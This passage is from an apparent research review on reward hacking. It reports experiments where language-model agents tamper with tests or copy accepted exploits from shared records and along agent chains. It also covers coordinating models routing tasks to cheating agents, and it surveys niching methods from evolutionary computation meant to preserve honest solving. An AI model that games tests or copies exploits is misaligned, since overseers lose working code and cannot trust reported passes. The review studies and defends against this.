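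Stopping the exploit did not always preserve honest solving. Strict instructions against editing the tests cut tampering to below 20%, but the share of puzzles solved fell to zero. Milder instructions left it near 40%. Reducing the reward for tampering by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 also kept tampering below 20%, and honest solving recovered and kept improving. This recovery shows that the contaminated examples had not destroyed the ability to solve the puzzles. However, the penalties applied from the start of reinforcement learning, so the result does not establish whether a model that already tampers 96% of the time would recover.

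The measured tampering rate also depends on how the model chooses each word. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 96.3% when it always chose the most probable next word, but 85.0% when it sampled from its probabilities. Up to 15% of the sampled answers were therefore free of tampering, and some of those may have been honest solutions that the usual test setting would miss.

Tampering on the puzzle also led to exploits elsewhere. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues measured what share of the programs that passed the visible tests had done so by cheating. For one Qwen coding model, that share rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. The exploits differed in form from those in the puzzle, so the model had not simply memorised one trick.

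### Copying without training

An exploit can also persist because it stays in the model's context. In an experiment from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten rounds of a word-guessing game with the earlier rounds still in context. Three of the five models sometimes found an exploit, often after several rounds, and a model that had used it once almost always used it again. The first use may not have caused the later ones, since the model may have been more inclined to cheat throughout some runs than others.

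*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that controlled what agents saw. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. Every programming problem had one faulty test, which correct code always failed, and the instructions forbade tailoring code to the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and have it rejected, or report the fault. Honest work was therefore never accepted, which made the gap between exploits and honest work as large as it can be. However, no agent received a reward or a weight update.

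When agents based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents that did not read it.

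One accepted exploit in the record had a large effect on three OpenAI models:

| Accepted exploits in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an exploit that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test. Because it was the only Anthropic model in the study, the result doesn't show whether Anthropic's training methods or other features of the model led to this behaviour.

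These agents often copied rejected exploits, although reinforcement alone would make such exploits rarer. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 exploits, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated. The exploit showed them how to pass a test that correct code could not pass. Acceptance made copying more likely, and adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Agents therefore seem to treat an exploit in a shared record both as a method and as a sign that using it is permitted.

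The weights stayed the same in all of these experiments, so honest behaviour was suppressed but could not have been lost. The suppression lasted as long as the agent could see its earlier conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted exploit cheated on 70% of new problems with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. But if a company keeps the record and every new agent reads it, suppression could last indefinitely. It could also become permanent if developers later train a model on the agents' accepted work, as the contaminated examples in the puzzle experiments suggest.

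### Clustering and warnings

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Submissions had no labels showing whether they had been accepted or rejected. On one problem, the share of non-planted agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted exploit to 30% three rounds later. Of agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

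Some networks were clustered, so that an agent's neighbours were mostly neighbours of one another, and others had random links. Clustering could slow an exploit because a second cheating agent exposes few agents that the first did not already reach. It also lets honest agents see mostly honest work, which is close to giving them a niche. Cheating reached 26% in clustered networks and 34% in random ones, but Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference. Agents in the same network influence each other, so power depends more on the number of networks than on the number of agents. The result justifies a larger experiment but is too weak to support clustering as a protection.

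There is stronger evidence that warnings reduce cheating. When the planted honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, the cheating rate was 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. In smaller teams with one cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. The timing of the warning also mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled exploit, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

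The presence of honest agents alone did not reduce cheating. A note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect. Cheating rose from zero when the record was empty to 14% when it showed six honest teammates failing the test. A preserved honest minority may therefore need a way to explain why its work fails.

The network figures for warnings come from a single problem. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated despite the planted exploit, so the size of any protective effect will depend heavily on the task. Planted honest agents also cannot switch to cheating, so keeping a quarter of a real population honest this way would require developers to identify those agents and exempt them from whatever changes the others.

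### When an exploit grows along a chain

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, combined the two causes of displacement. They first used reinforcement learning to produce agents that cheat, following the methods of Anthropic's study of hacking in production training. They then let untrained agents read the cheating agents' work. Two cheating agents, based on open models with 12 and 14 billion parameters, used different exploits.

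Each untrained agent read several programs that had passed on other tasks, then wrote a program for a new one. After reading ten programs from the 14-billion-parameter source, Claude Opus 4.7 used the exploit in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. The other source's exploit looked less like ordinary test code, and the three models used it in 19%, 15% and 0% of submissions respectively. Some weaker models copied little, perhaps because they could not reproduce the exploit. GPT-5.5 used the exploit more often when it could try again after a failure. With the 14-billion-parameter source, it did so in up to 25% of the tasks on which its first attempt failed.

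The contrast between Claude Opus 4.7 here and Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's study does not show that newer models are safe. Vaid's instructions explicitly forbade cheating, while the agents in this experiment received no such rule. The exploits and problems also differed.

Next, Hu and colleagues arranged agents in chains. Each agent read passing programs from the agent before it, and only the first read the original source's work. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing programs are exploits and each agent reads k of them. The chance of reading one exploit is about k × x. Let θ be the probability that an agent which has read exactly one exploit produces one itself, and u the probability that an agent which has read none passes without cheating. Exploits then make up about k × x × θ / u of the next agent's passing programs, so each step multiplies their fraction by

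R = k × θ / u

Rare exploits spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. If honest solutions pass 60% of the time, as in the two-behaviour example, and there are five programs to read, R exceeds 1 when θ is above 12%. On harder tasks with a 20% pass rate, θ only has to be above 4%. A low honest pass rate therefore favours exploits both in training, where it raises the exploit's advantage, and in chains, where it leaves fewer honest programs to dilute the exploits.

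R corresponds to the exploit's invasion growth rate, so a value below 1 does not show that honest solving could recover once it is rare. Under the theory, an exploit with R below 1 can also spread if it starts out common enough, like a species with an Allee effect.

The measurements fit the theory fairly well. Exploits generally became diluted along the chain across the full set of tasks, but they spread on tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro normally solved no more than half the time. Over the six steps, the code also gained increasingly persuasive comments justifying the exploit. The researchers estimated R at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) for exploits with such comments and below 1 for those without. The exploit therefore changed somewhat as it spread, which complicates any defence designed around its original form.

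Hu and colleagues then tested whether adding honest programs could stop exploits from growing. They mixed in programs that had passed a stricter check, and calculated that exploits should begin to decline once these made up about 53% of the candidate submissions. Exploits grew with no added programs, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on exploits by the third step. This shows directly that adding honest solutions can reverse displacement, although these solutions came from outside and had to be verified. The honest share would probably fall again if the additions stopped while R remained above 1.

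A reviewer between agents also changes the threshold, because it multiplies R by the ratio of its acceptance rate for exploits to its acceptance rate for other passing programs. With R at 3.4, the reviewer must accept exploits less than 29% as often as other passing programs to keep exploits from spreading. In the experiments, reviewers blocked most exploits but also rejected some genuine solutions, and most reviewers let more exploits through when they could see that the tests had passed.

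### When cheating agents get more of the work

Honest solving can become rarer even if no agent learns or copies anything. Hu and colleagues asked coordinating models to choose one of four coding agents for each task. One of the agents had learned to cheat. The coordinating models could see each agent's cost, earlier submissions and record of passing the flawed tests. Several chose the cheating agent more often than they chose the same model without the exploit training. Several of these still preferred the cheating agent when the researchers removed the information about size and cost.

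This is selection within a population. The honest agents keep their weights and skills but receive fewer tasks, so correcting the pass records could bring them back into use. Routing more tasks to the cheating agent can also add to the other causes of displacement. If the agents share their work, the others have more exploits to copy, and developers who train on the team's accepted output would reinforce those exploits.

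In a related experiment, four agents attempted the same task, and another model wrote the final program after seeing all four attempts and their test results. When only the cheating agent passed, up to 43% of final programs contained an exploit, depending on the model that wrote them. When at least one honest agent also passed, the figure was below 1% for every model.

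## Niching methods in evolutionary computation

Evolutionary algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions by copying the better ones with random changes and discarding the worse ones. A change may be a mutation, which alters one candidate, or a crossover, which combines two. Each candidate's score is called its fitness, which in the two-behaviour example is its average reward. These algorithms' form of displacement is premature convergence, in which the population collapses into near-copies of one candidate before it has explored the alternatives (Sudholt, 2018, *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*).

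Since the 1970s, researchers have designed niching methods to prevent this collapse by making similar candidates compete mainly with one another. These researchers usually want several good solutions, or one better solution, and care little whether a worse type lasts. Some methods still protect a lower-scoring type indefinitely, while others only delay its loss or protect it only if its score is high enough.

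### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing treats the fitness available at each peak, or good region, as a limited resource that the candidates there must divide. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, credit Holland with the idea and Goldberg and Richardson with improving it. A candidate x has the shared fitness

f(x) / Σ sh(x, y)

where f(x) is its ordinary fitness and the sum runs over every member y of the population, including x itself. The sharing function sh equals 1 for identical candidates and 0 for candidates at least σ apart, where σ is the niche radius. In between, it usually falls in a straight line:

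sh(x, y) = 1 − d(x, y) / σ

where d is the distance between the two candidates.

In the two-behaviour example, suppose a population of N policies has an honest share of p. Let sh be 1 between policies of the same kind and s between an honest policy and an exploiting one. The shared fitnesses are then

honest: 0.6 / (N × [p + s(1 − p)])

exploit: 1.0 / (N × [(1 − p) + sp])

When honest solving is very rare, these become 0.6 / (N × s) and 1.0 / N. Honest solving recovers only if 0.6 / s is greater than 1, so s must be below 0.6. Setting the two shared fitnesses equal gives the share at which honest solving settles:

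p = (0.6 − s) / (1.6 × (1 − s))

The lower-scoring type's final share is 37.5% when s is 0, 12.5% when s is 0.5 and zero when s reaches 0.6. The formula is the same as for the final share in the ecological competition model, with s as the niche overlap ρ. The limit of 0.6 is the lower bound in Chesson's inequality. Under fitness sharing, a lower-scoring type can last indefinitely, but only if its peak is high enough relative to the overlap.

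With the straight-line sharing function, an overlap below 0.6 means honest and exploiting policies lie more than 0.4σ apart, so a radius that is too large eliminates honest solving. If the radius is too small, the algorithm treats variants of one behaviour as separate niches. If none of the policies overlap, three variants of the exploit would cut the honest share from 37.5% to 17% (0.6 / 3.6), and three honest variants with one exploit would raise it to 64%. Sareni and Krähenbühl consider choosing the radius the method's main flaw, because it requires knowing in advance how far apart the peaks are.

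Dividing fitness is less likely to eliminate honest solving than the similarity penalty described earlier, under which a second kind of exploit could be enough to do so. With m kinds of exploit and no overlap, honest solving keeps a share of 0.6 / (0.6 + m), which never reaches zero. But if honest solving overlaps with each exploit by s and the exploits don't overlap with one another, it survives only if s is below 0.6 / m, which is 0.3 for two exploits.

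Sareni and Krähenbühl tested fitness sharing on a function with five peaks, ranging in height from 1.0 to 0.25. Their sharing radius of 0.1 was smaller than the distance between any two peaks, so the peaks did not overlap, and even the lowest should have kept about 7% of the population. Sharing worked well, but with only 30 candidates, some ways of choosing parents failed to maintain all five peaks.

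Sharing did much worse on a harder function with 32 best peaks of height 5 and several million others between 3.2 and 4.6. It found none of the best peaks because it put too little pressure on candidates to move from a good peak to a slightly better one. A common remedy is to raise fitness to a high power before sharing, and a power of 15 made the best peaks easier to find. In the two-behaviour example, the same power reduces honest solving's fitness from 0.6 to 0.0005. Honest solving would then settle at about 0.05% even without overlap between the two behaviours, so this remedy removes nearly all the protection that sharing provides.

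### Crowding and clearing

Crowding changes which candidate a newcomer replaces, without altering fitness scores. In De Jong's original version, a newcomer replaces the most similar member of a small random sample. The sample often contains no member of the newcomer's niche, so the newcomer replaces a candidate from another niche. Mahfoud's deterministic crowding instead compares each child with the more similar of its parents and replaces that parent only if the child scores higher.

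Without crossover, this rule divides the population into separate lines of descent. Honest lines never compete with exploiting ones, so the reward gap between them doesn't matter. But a mutation can turn an honest policy's child into an exploiter, which then beats its parent, whereas an exploiter's honest child loses to its parent. If 1% of honest policies' children become exploiters, about 63% of honest lines will have become exploiters after each has produced 100 children. Honest policies therefore survive for a time, or indefinitely if no mutation can turn them into exploiters.

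Crossover can cause the same loss. In one of Sareni and Krähenbühl's five-peak tests, which used no mutation, deterministic crowding found every peak within the first few generations. Children on the fourth peak then gradually replaced the candidates on the third, and by generation 200 the third peak had no candidates left.

Restricted tournament selection, in which a newcomer competes with the most similar member of a random sample, was less prone to such errors. An exploiting newcomer competes with an honest policy only if the sample contains no exploiters. With samples of four, this happens 6% of the time when honest policies make up half the population, but only 0.2% when they make up a fifth. The honest share therefore erodes much more slowly by this route as honest policies become rare.

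Probabilistic crowding sometimes lets a lower-fitness candidate survive. A child replaces its parent with a probability equal to the child's fitness divided by the sum of the two. An exploiting child replaces an honest parent 62.5% of the time, and an honest child replaces an exploiting parent 37.5% of the time. If mutations in each direction are equally likely, honest solving settles at 37.5% of the population, the same as under fitness sharing without overlap. If an honest policy is ten times as likely to mutate into an exploiter as the reverse, honest solving settles at about 6%.

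Probabilistic crowding selects so leniently that it is slow to improve solutions. *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2022) reports that the method needs exponential time to find the peaks of a simple test function, even when moderate exponential scaling exaggerates the differences in fitness.

Pétrowski's clearing method gives a niche's resources only to its best members. The algorithm goes through the population from highest to lowest fitness. Each candidate whose fitness has not been set to zero becomes a winner, along with the next-best candidates within a radius σ of it, up to the niche's capacity. The algorithm then sets the fitness of all others within that radius to zero.

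An honest policy farther than σ from every exploiter keeps its fitness of 0.6, so it outranks all surplus exploiters, whose fitness is zero. It survives indefinitely, however large the reward gap, if the algorithm carries winners over to the next generation and the population has room for the winners of every niche. But an honest policy inside the radius of a full exploit niche gets zero fitness, even if it scores 0.99. Sareni and Krähenbühl found that clearing performed best among the methods they compared when the radius and capacity were set correctly. On the function with 32 best peaks, it kept 14 or 15 of them.

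### Species and islands

NEAT, a method for evolving the structure of neural networks as well as their weights, protects new types so that they have time to improve. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving NN's through Augmenting Topologies*, explain that a new node or connection usually lowers a network's fitness at first. Without protection, the network would disappear before evolution could adjust its weights. NEAT therefore divides the population into species according to the distance

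δ = c₁E/G + c₂D/G + c₃W

E and D count the connection genes that only one of the two networks has. E counts those newer than any gene in the other network, and D counts the rest. G is the number of genes in the larger network, W is the average difference between matching weights, and the c's set the importance of each term. A network joins the first species whose representative is close enough, or starts a new species if no representative is.

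Each member's fitness is divided by the size of its species, and species receive offspring in proportion to the resulting totals, so a species' number of offspring depends on its average fitness, not its size. An honest species averaging 0.6 would get 37.5% of the offspring, and an exploiting species averaging 1.0 would get 62.5%.

This protection has a time limit. In the published experiments, a species could not reproduce if its best score had not improved for 15 generations. When the whole population stalled for more than 20 generations, only the top two species could reproduce. These rules might suit an honest policy that can catch up with practice, but one stuck at 60% would lose its place. An exploit that scores 1.0 cannot improve either, but once two species use it, the second rule favours them over honest solving.

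NEAT also compares networks by their connections and weights rather than their behaviour. In most of the experiments, c₃, the coefficient on the average weight difference, was 0.4 and the species threshold was 3.0. Two networks with identical connections would therefore belong to different species only if their weights differed by more than 7.5 on average. An honest network and an exploiting one with the same structure could easily end up in the same species, where NEAT removes the lowest scorers before reproduction.

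Island models separate candidates by location. Several populations evolve independently, and at regular intervals each sends copies of selected candidates to its neighbours. Sudholt explains that this slows the spread of any one type, but also lets successful islands take over those stuck at low fitness. An island of honest policies at 0.6 would look like one of these stuck islands. An exploit that arises on one of ten islands needs at least nine rounds of migration to reach the last if the islands form a one-way ring, but only one if every island sends migrants to every other. A lower-scoring type therefore survives only for a time unless its island stops accepting migrants.

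Sudholt describes a problem that Lässig and Sudholt constructed to show the benefit of such takeovers. At each stage a candidate can collect ones or zeros, which initially earn the same, but the score for zeros is capped. A single large population or a set of islands without migration is likely to get stuck at some stage and then need exponential time. Islands with suitable migration finish in polynomial time, because those that chose ones replace those that chose zeros. Migration is thus useful in large part because it replaces whatever has stopped improving, and that replacement would also eliminate honest solving.

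### The MAP-Elites archive

MAP-Elites goes further than these methods by reserving places for different types. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, have the user choose a few features of interest, which form the behaviour descriptor. For a robot these might be height and weight. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into intervals, which creates a grid of cells, and fills the grid with random candidates. It then repeats three steps:

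1. Choose an occupied cell at random, copy its candidate and alter the copy.
2. Measure the new candidate's score and behaviour descriptor.
3. Place it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score. Otherwise discard it.

Candidates compete only within a cell, so a type survives, however low its score, unless a better candidate lands in its cell. Its score doesn't affect its chance of reproducing either. If honest policies hold one of ten occupied cells, they supply 10% of the parents whether the reward gap is 0.4 or 0.04.

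Mouret and Clune give an example that resembles the problem of preserving honest solving. In earlier work on evolving soft robots, researchers wanted designs that used a stiff, bone-like material, but selection for performance rarely produced any. Rewarding the material directly might have led to too much of it, and nobody knew the right amount. When the amount of this material is one dimension of the grid, MAP-Elites searches for the best robot at every level, including levels that ordinary selection would abandon.

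In an experiment on small pattern-recognition neural networks, Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with three alternatives over 20 runs each. Its grid arranged networks by modularity and connection cost. MAP-Elites filled more cells than the alternatives and found better networks for them. Its best network also outperformed the best from an algorithm that selected only for performance, evidently because mediocre networks in some cells served as starting points for better ones in other cells.

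### Choosing a behaviour descriptor

If an exploit falls into the same cell as an honest policy, it immediately replaces that policy because its reward is higher. For example, if the descriptor is patch length, no honest policy remains once exploits padded to every length have appeared.

Sorting patches by whether they interfere with the tests, the better choice suggested earlier, keeps test-deleting policies out of the honest cell. But a policy that copies the real fix from the repository's later history changes no tests and always passes, so it replaces the honest policy in that cell. Within each cell, MAP-Elites selects for the highest score, just as ordinary training does, so it favours any form of cheating that the descriptor doesn't measure.

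For text, the difficulty extends to the rule that turns similarities into groups. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, divided 3,139 short texts into species in four ways, combining two similarity measures with two grouping rules. One measure compared sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. The other used a language model's estimate of whether two texts imply each other. The leader rule admits a text to a species if it is close enough to the species' best member. The chain rule links neighbours to neighbours, so the two ends of a chain may have little in common.

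| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Species | Members off their species' main topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 356 | 0.14% |
| Embeddings | Chain | 167 | 1.7% |
| Mutual implication | Leader | 463 | 6.6% |
| Mutual implication | Chain | 10 | 80.6% |

With mutual implication and the chain rule, one species contained 96% of the texts assigned to any species. The same could happen with patches. A patch that fixes most of a bug but hard-codes the answer to one test might link honest patches to outright exploits, and the algorithm would then treat them all as competitors. Counting species would not reliably reveal this problem, since Shelar and Desell found that configurations with more species did not consistently have more varied top-scoring texts.

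*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to choose cell boundaries. Its algorithm scores each candidate by its average distance, in behaviour descriptor, from the k most similar candidates with higher fitness. If no candidate is fitter, the score is infinite. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring candidates, so a less fit one survives only if it behaves differently from the fitter ones.

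The size of the reward gap between honest and exploiting policies makes no difference. Suppose the exploiters' rewards differ slightly, and the descriptor clearly separates exploiters from honest policies. Every exploiter except the best has a fitter near-copy, so its rank score is near zero. The best honest policy's k nearest fitter rivals are all exploiters, which are far away. The next best honest policy has one honest policy among its k nearest fitter rivals, the one after that has two, and so on. About k honest policies therefore rank above the surplus exploiters and survive indefinitely.

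This protection fails if the exploiters all score exactly 1.0, as exploits that always pass the tests would. No policy then scores higher than they do, so they all have infinite rank scores. If there are enough of them to fill the population, no honest policy survives. Breaking ties at random would restore the protection.

The experiments used simulated robots, whose scores rarely tie. Over ten runs per task, Dominated Novelty Search clearly outperformed MAP-Elites in two of three walking environments and did about as well in the third. In mazes with descriptors of up to 60 dimensions, where most cells of a grid are unreachable, it outperformed MAP-Elites throughout.

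Two of the walking environments come close to the hard case. In both, the robot scored higher for using less energy and got no reward for moving, and its descriptor was its final position. A robot that travels far presumably uses more energy than one that stays near the start, so selection on score alone would discard it. Covering the map requires keeping these lower-scoring robots. But final position is easy to measure accurately, and these environments have no equivalent of an exploiter that can pass for an honest policy.

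### Lucky scores

MAP-Elites normally evaluates each candidate once. When evaluations are noisy, a candidate with a lucky score can keep better ones out of a cell, and a misleading measurement of a candidate's behaviour can put it in the wrong cell (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022, *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*).

Suppose each evaluation consists of ten programming tasks. A policy that solves half of such tasks will solve at least eight in 5.5% of evaluations. Once it occupies a cell with a score of 0.8, a better policy that solves 60% of tasks can replace it only by solving nine or ten, which happens in 4.6% of evaluations. The algorithm never retests the occupant, so its lucky score stays in place until another policy exceeds it.

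Descriptor errors are more dangerous for honest solving. A policy that cheats on 20% of tasks has about an 11% chance of not cheating at all in a ten-task evaluation, which would let it enter the honest cell. With 50 tasks per evaluation, the chance falls to about 1 in 70,000.

Flageat and colleagues describe three remedies. The simplest evaluates every candidate several times and averages the results, which takes a lot of computation. Adaptive sampling distributes the extra evaluations more efficiently and removes candidates whose measured behaviour falls outside their cell too often. Deep-grid keeps several candidates in each cell and treats them as repeated samples of the same candidate. Adaptive sampling looks the most useful for protecting honest solving, because it could remove a candidate that cheats only occasionally after it had entered the honest cell. The method still needs a descriptor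 that registers the cheating when it occurs.

### What runtime theory covers

In runtime theory, researchers prove how many evaluations an algorithm needs, on average, to reach a goal. Much of their work on niching uses a test function called TwoMax. A candidate is a string of n bits, and its score is the number of ones or zeros, whichever is larger. The function has two equally high peaks, all ones and all zeros, which are as far apart as possible.

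The algorithms in Sudholt's survey keep μ candidates and create one mutated child at a time. The table shows whether they find both peaks in a reasonable time. The failure results apply to populations that are not too large. Under clearing, κ is the capacity of each niche.

| Method | Does it find both peaks? |
|---|---|
| No niching | Almost never |
| Forbidding identical candidates | Almost never |
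| Forbidding candidates with equal scores | Almost never |
| Deterministic crowding | With a probability of at least 1 − 2^(1−μ) |
| Fitness sharing | Yes, if μ is at least 3 |
| Clearing | Yes, if μ is at least κn²/4 |

With 20 candidates, deterministic crowding fails less than once in 500,000 runs. For 30-bit strings and one winner per niche, the guarantee for clearing requires a population of at least 225, although smaller populations may also succeed.

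Since the peaks are equal, the successes don't show that a method could preserve a lower peak. Forbidding identical candidates doesn't preserve even the second equal peak, because the population fills up with slight variations on the first. A training method that encouraged many different wordings of an exploit could have the same weakness.

Fitness sharing can even recover a type that has disappeared. If all the candidates start on one side, they first climb towards that side's peak. When several gather near the top, sharing lowers their fitness so much that some of the others move back down and eventually reach the opposite peak. On TwoMax, the lowest point between the peaks still scores half as much as the peaks themselves. A coding policy halfway between cheating and honest solving might pass no tests, in which case sharing could not recover a lost type this way.

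Producing several children at once can undo the benefit of fitness sharing. If too many appear in one cluster, every member's shared fitness falls, and the whole cluster may die out. With two parents and two children per generation, both survivors almost always end up on the same peak.

There is less theory for unequal peaks. Sudholt notes that clearing still works when the two sides of TwoMax have different slopes, whereas the analysis of fitness sharing depends on the exact fitness values. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) comes closer to the hard case. One of its problems is to choose a limited number of items with the greatest combined value, where each further item tends to add less. Its version of MAP-Elites uses the number of chosen items as the descriptor, so small sets keep their own cells even though larger ones are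 usually worth more.

Those small sets serve as starting points for better large ones. If every further item adds no more than it would have added to a smaller set, MAP-Elites reaches at least 63% of the best possible value in polynomial time on average. On some problems, an ordinary algorithm with the same population size needs exponential time to reach even about half of the best value. The guarantee therefore relies on keeping lower-scoring candidates. But the number of items in a set is easy to count exactly, and Qian and colleagues care only about the best solution the algorithm finds.

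### Competing for tasks

Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, avoid behaviour descriptors, which they expect to become harder to design as models and tasks grow more complex. Their method, M2N2, creates new models by merging the weights of existing ones, and preserves variety by making the models compete for training examples. If answers are simply right or wrong, each example is worth one point, which the models that solve it divide equally. A model's fitness is the total

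Σ s_j / z_j

where s_j is 1 if the model solves example j and 0 otherwise, and z_j is the number of models in the population that solve it. A model can therefore survive with a low overall score if it solves examples that few others can. This is called implicit fitness sharing, because no one has to specify which models are similar.

In one experiment, researchers merged a model specialised in mathematics with one specialised in using a shopping website. The mathematics model scored 74% on mathematics and 0% on shopping, while the shopping model scored 6% on mathematics and 89% on shopping. The best merged model scored 40% on mathematics and 87% on shopping, averaged over three runs. Its mean across the two tasks was 63.5%, compared with 60.1% for MAP-Elites and 60.0% for a standard genetic algorithm. Each specialist was much better than the other at its own task, so the experiment did not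 test whether a type survives when a rival beats it at every task.

Abrantes and colleagues also evolved small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Weak networks gradually died out under M2N2, while MAP-Elites kept them in their reserved cells. The researchers consider this a drawback of MAP-Elites because they want strong models to merge. It would be an advantage for someone trying to preserve honest solving when it earns less reward than an exploit.

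Implicit sharing would not protect honest solving in the two-behaviour example. Honest policies solve 60% of the tasks, but the exploit passes the tests on every task, so honest policies are never the only ones to pass. Both kinds of policy get equal shares of the points on that 60%, and the exploiters also divide the points from the remaining 40% among themselves. The exploiters therefore have higher fitness however rare honest solving becomes.

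A few tasks on which the exploit fails would change this. Suppose a fraction q of tasks has a check that no exploit can pass, and all honest policies solve the same 60% of tasks as before. Honest policies alone then divide the points for 0.6q of the tasks, while exploiters alone divide those for 0.4(1 − q). The population settles at an honest share of

0.6q / (0.6q + 0.4(1 − q))

With exploit-proof checks on 10% of tasks, honest solving keeps about 14% of the population, and with checks on 5% it keeps about 7%. If honest policies become rare, their share recovers because fewer of them divide the same points. Under ordinary selection by average reward, the checks would have to cover more than 40% of tasks to preserve honest solving, the same threshold as for audits without a penalty.

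## Reinforcement learning with several policies

In reinforcement learning, a policy keeps learning after an algorithm selects it. A population can therefore lose its honest policies either because copies of a higher-reward policy replace them or because they learn the exploit themselves. Most multi-policy methods do little to prevent either, because their designers wanted higher reward and treated variety among policies as a way to get it.

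### Copying the best performers

The most widely used method actively removes low scorers. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each update that ordinary training leaves fixed. Every member of the population trains in parallel with its own hyperparameters and repeats four steps:

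1. Train for a while.
2. Measure current performance.
3. If performance is poor compared with the rest of the population, copy the weights and hyperparameters of a better member.
4. Alter the copied hyperparameters slightly and continue.

At the end, the algorithm returns the member with the highest score.

In one version of step 3, each member of the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. Suppose there are ten honest coding policies with a pass rate of 60% and ten exploiters that always pass. If the scores are accurate, the first round of copying replaces four honest policies, the second replaces four more, and the third replaces the last two. A reward gap of 0.04 would have the same effect as the gap of 0.4 here, because only the ranking matters.

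In another version, members copy each other less often when the reward gap is small. Each member compares its last ten rewards with those of a randomly chosen member, and copies that member only if its average is higher by a statistically significant amount. With the conventional 5% threshold, an honest policy must fail at least four of its ten tasks before it copies an exploiter. An honest policy with a 60% pass rate would do so in 62% of comparisons, and one with a 90% pass rate in about 1%. Repeated comparisons would still remove the honest policies eventually.

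The method increased the best agent's average score on a set of navigation and memory tasks from 93% to 106% of human performance. But Jaderberg and colleagues also traced the ancestry of two populations, one playing an Atari game and one generating images, and found that in each, every final member descended from a single initial member. Several other lineages had lasted a long time before disappearing. The researchers attribute their loss to the copying rule, under which the number of surviving lineages can only fall.

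### Slower copying

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) tried to correct the method's preference for quick gains. Lowering the learning rate, for example, usually improves a network's score at once but can limit its final score. The paper divided the population into groups. One group still selected for current performance, while the others selected for how fast a network improved when it trained with another group's hyperparameters. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, the resulting schedules reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for the original method and 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand.

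Selecting for improvement could give an honest policy time to catch up. The method gives a network no credit for consistently scoring higher than another unless it is also improving faster, so an exploiter stuck at 1.0 would have no advantage over an honest policy still learning to fix bugs. If the honest policy's pass rate were fixed at 60% and the exploiter's at 100%, neither would be improving, and chance would decide which one the slower groups kept. The group that selects for current performance would still favour the exploiter.

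Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, traced the problem to how often agents copy one another. They divided 32 agents into four groups of eight, which copied every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps respectively. In each round, a group's bottom quarter copies its top quarter, and members of the next quarter up can be replaced by better agents from other groups. When a slower group takes in an agent from a faster one, it keeps only the agent's weights, to avoid importing hyperparameters that bring quick gains and then stagnation.

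The table gives typical rewards on five simulated walking and running tasks after a billion steps. "Independent runs" means 32 agents that have random hyperparameters and never copy one another.

| Task | Independent runs | Original method | Multiple frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
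| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

The original method did worse than no copying on four of the five tasks. To find out whether bad hyperparameters were the only cause, Doulazmi and colleagues gave every agent the same fixed values, so that only weights could spread. The original method could still fall behind independent runs, which shows that losing variety harms even someone who cares only about reward.

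As in the island models, slower copying only delays the loss of a lower-scoring type. Suppose the slowest group consists of eight honest policies and the other three groups are all exploiters. In the first round, two exploiters migrate in and replace two honest policies. In the second, two more do the same, and another two honest policies copy exploiters already in the group, which leaves two honest policies. These disappear in the third round. This takes at most 150 million steps of a billion-step run. Importing weights without hyperparameters makes no difference, because the exploit is in the weights.

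### Driving policies out of a crowded strategy

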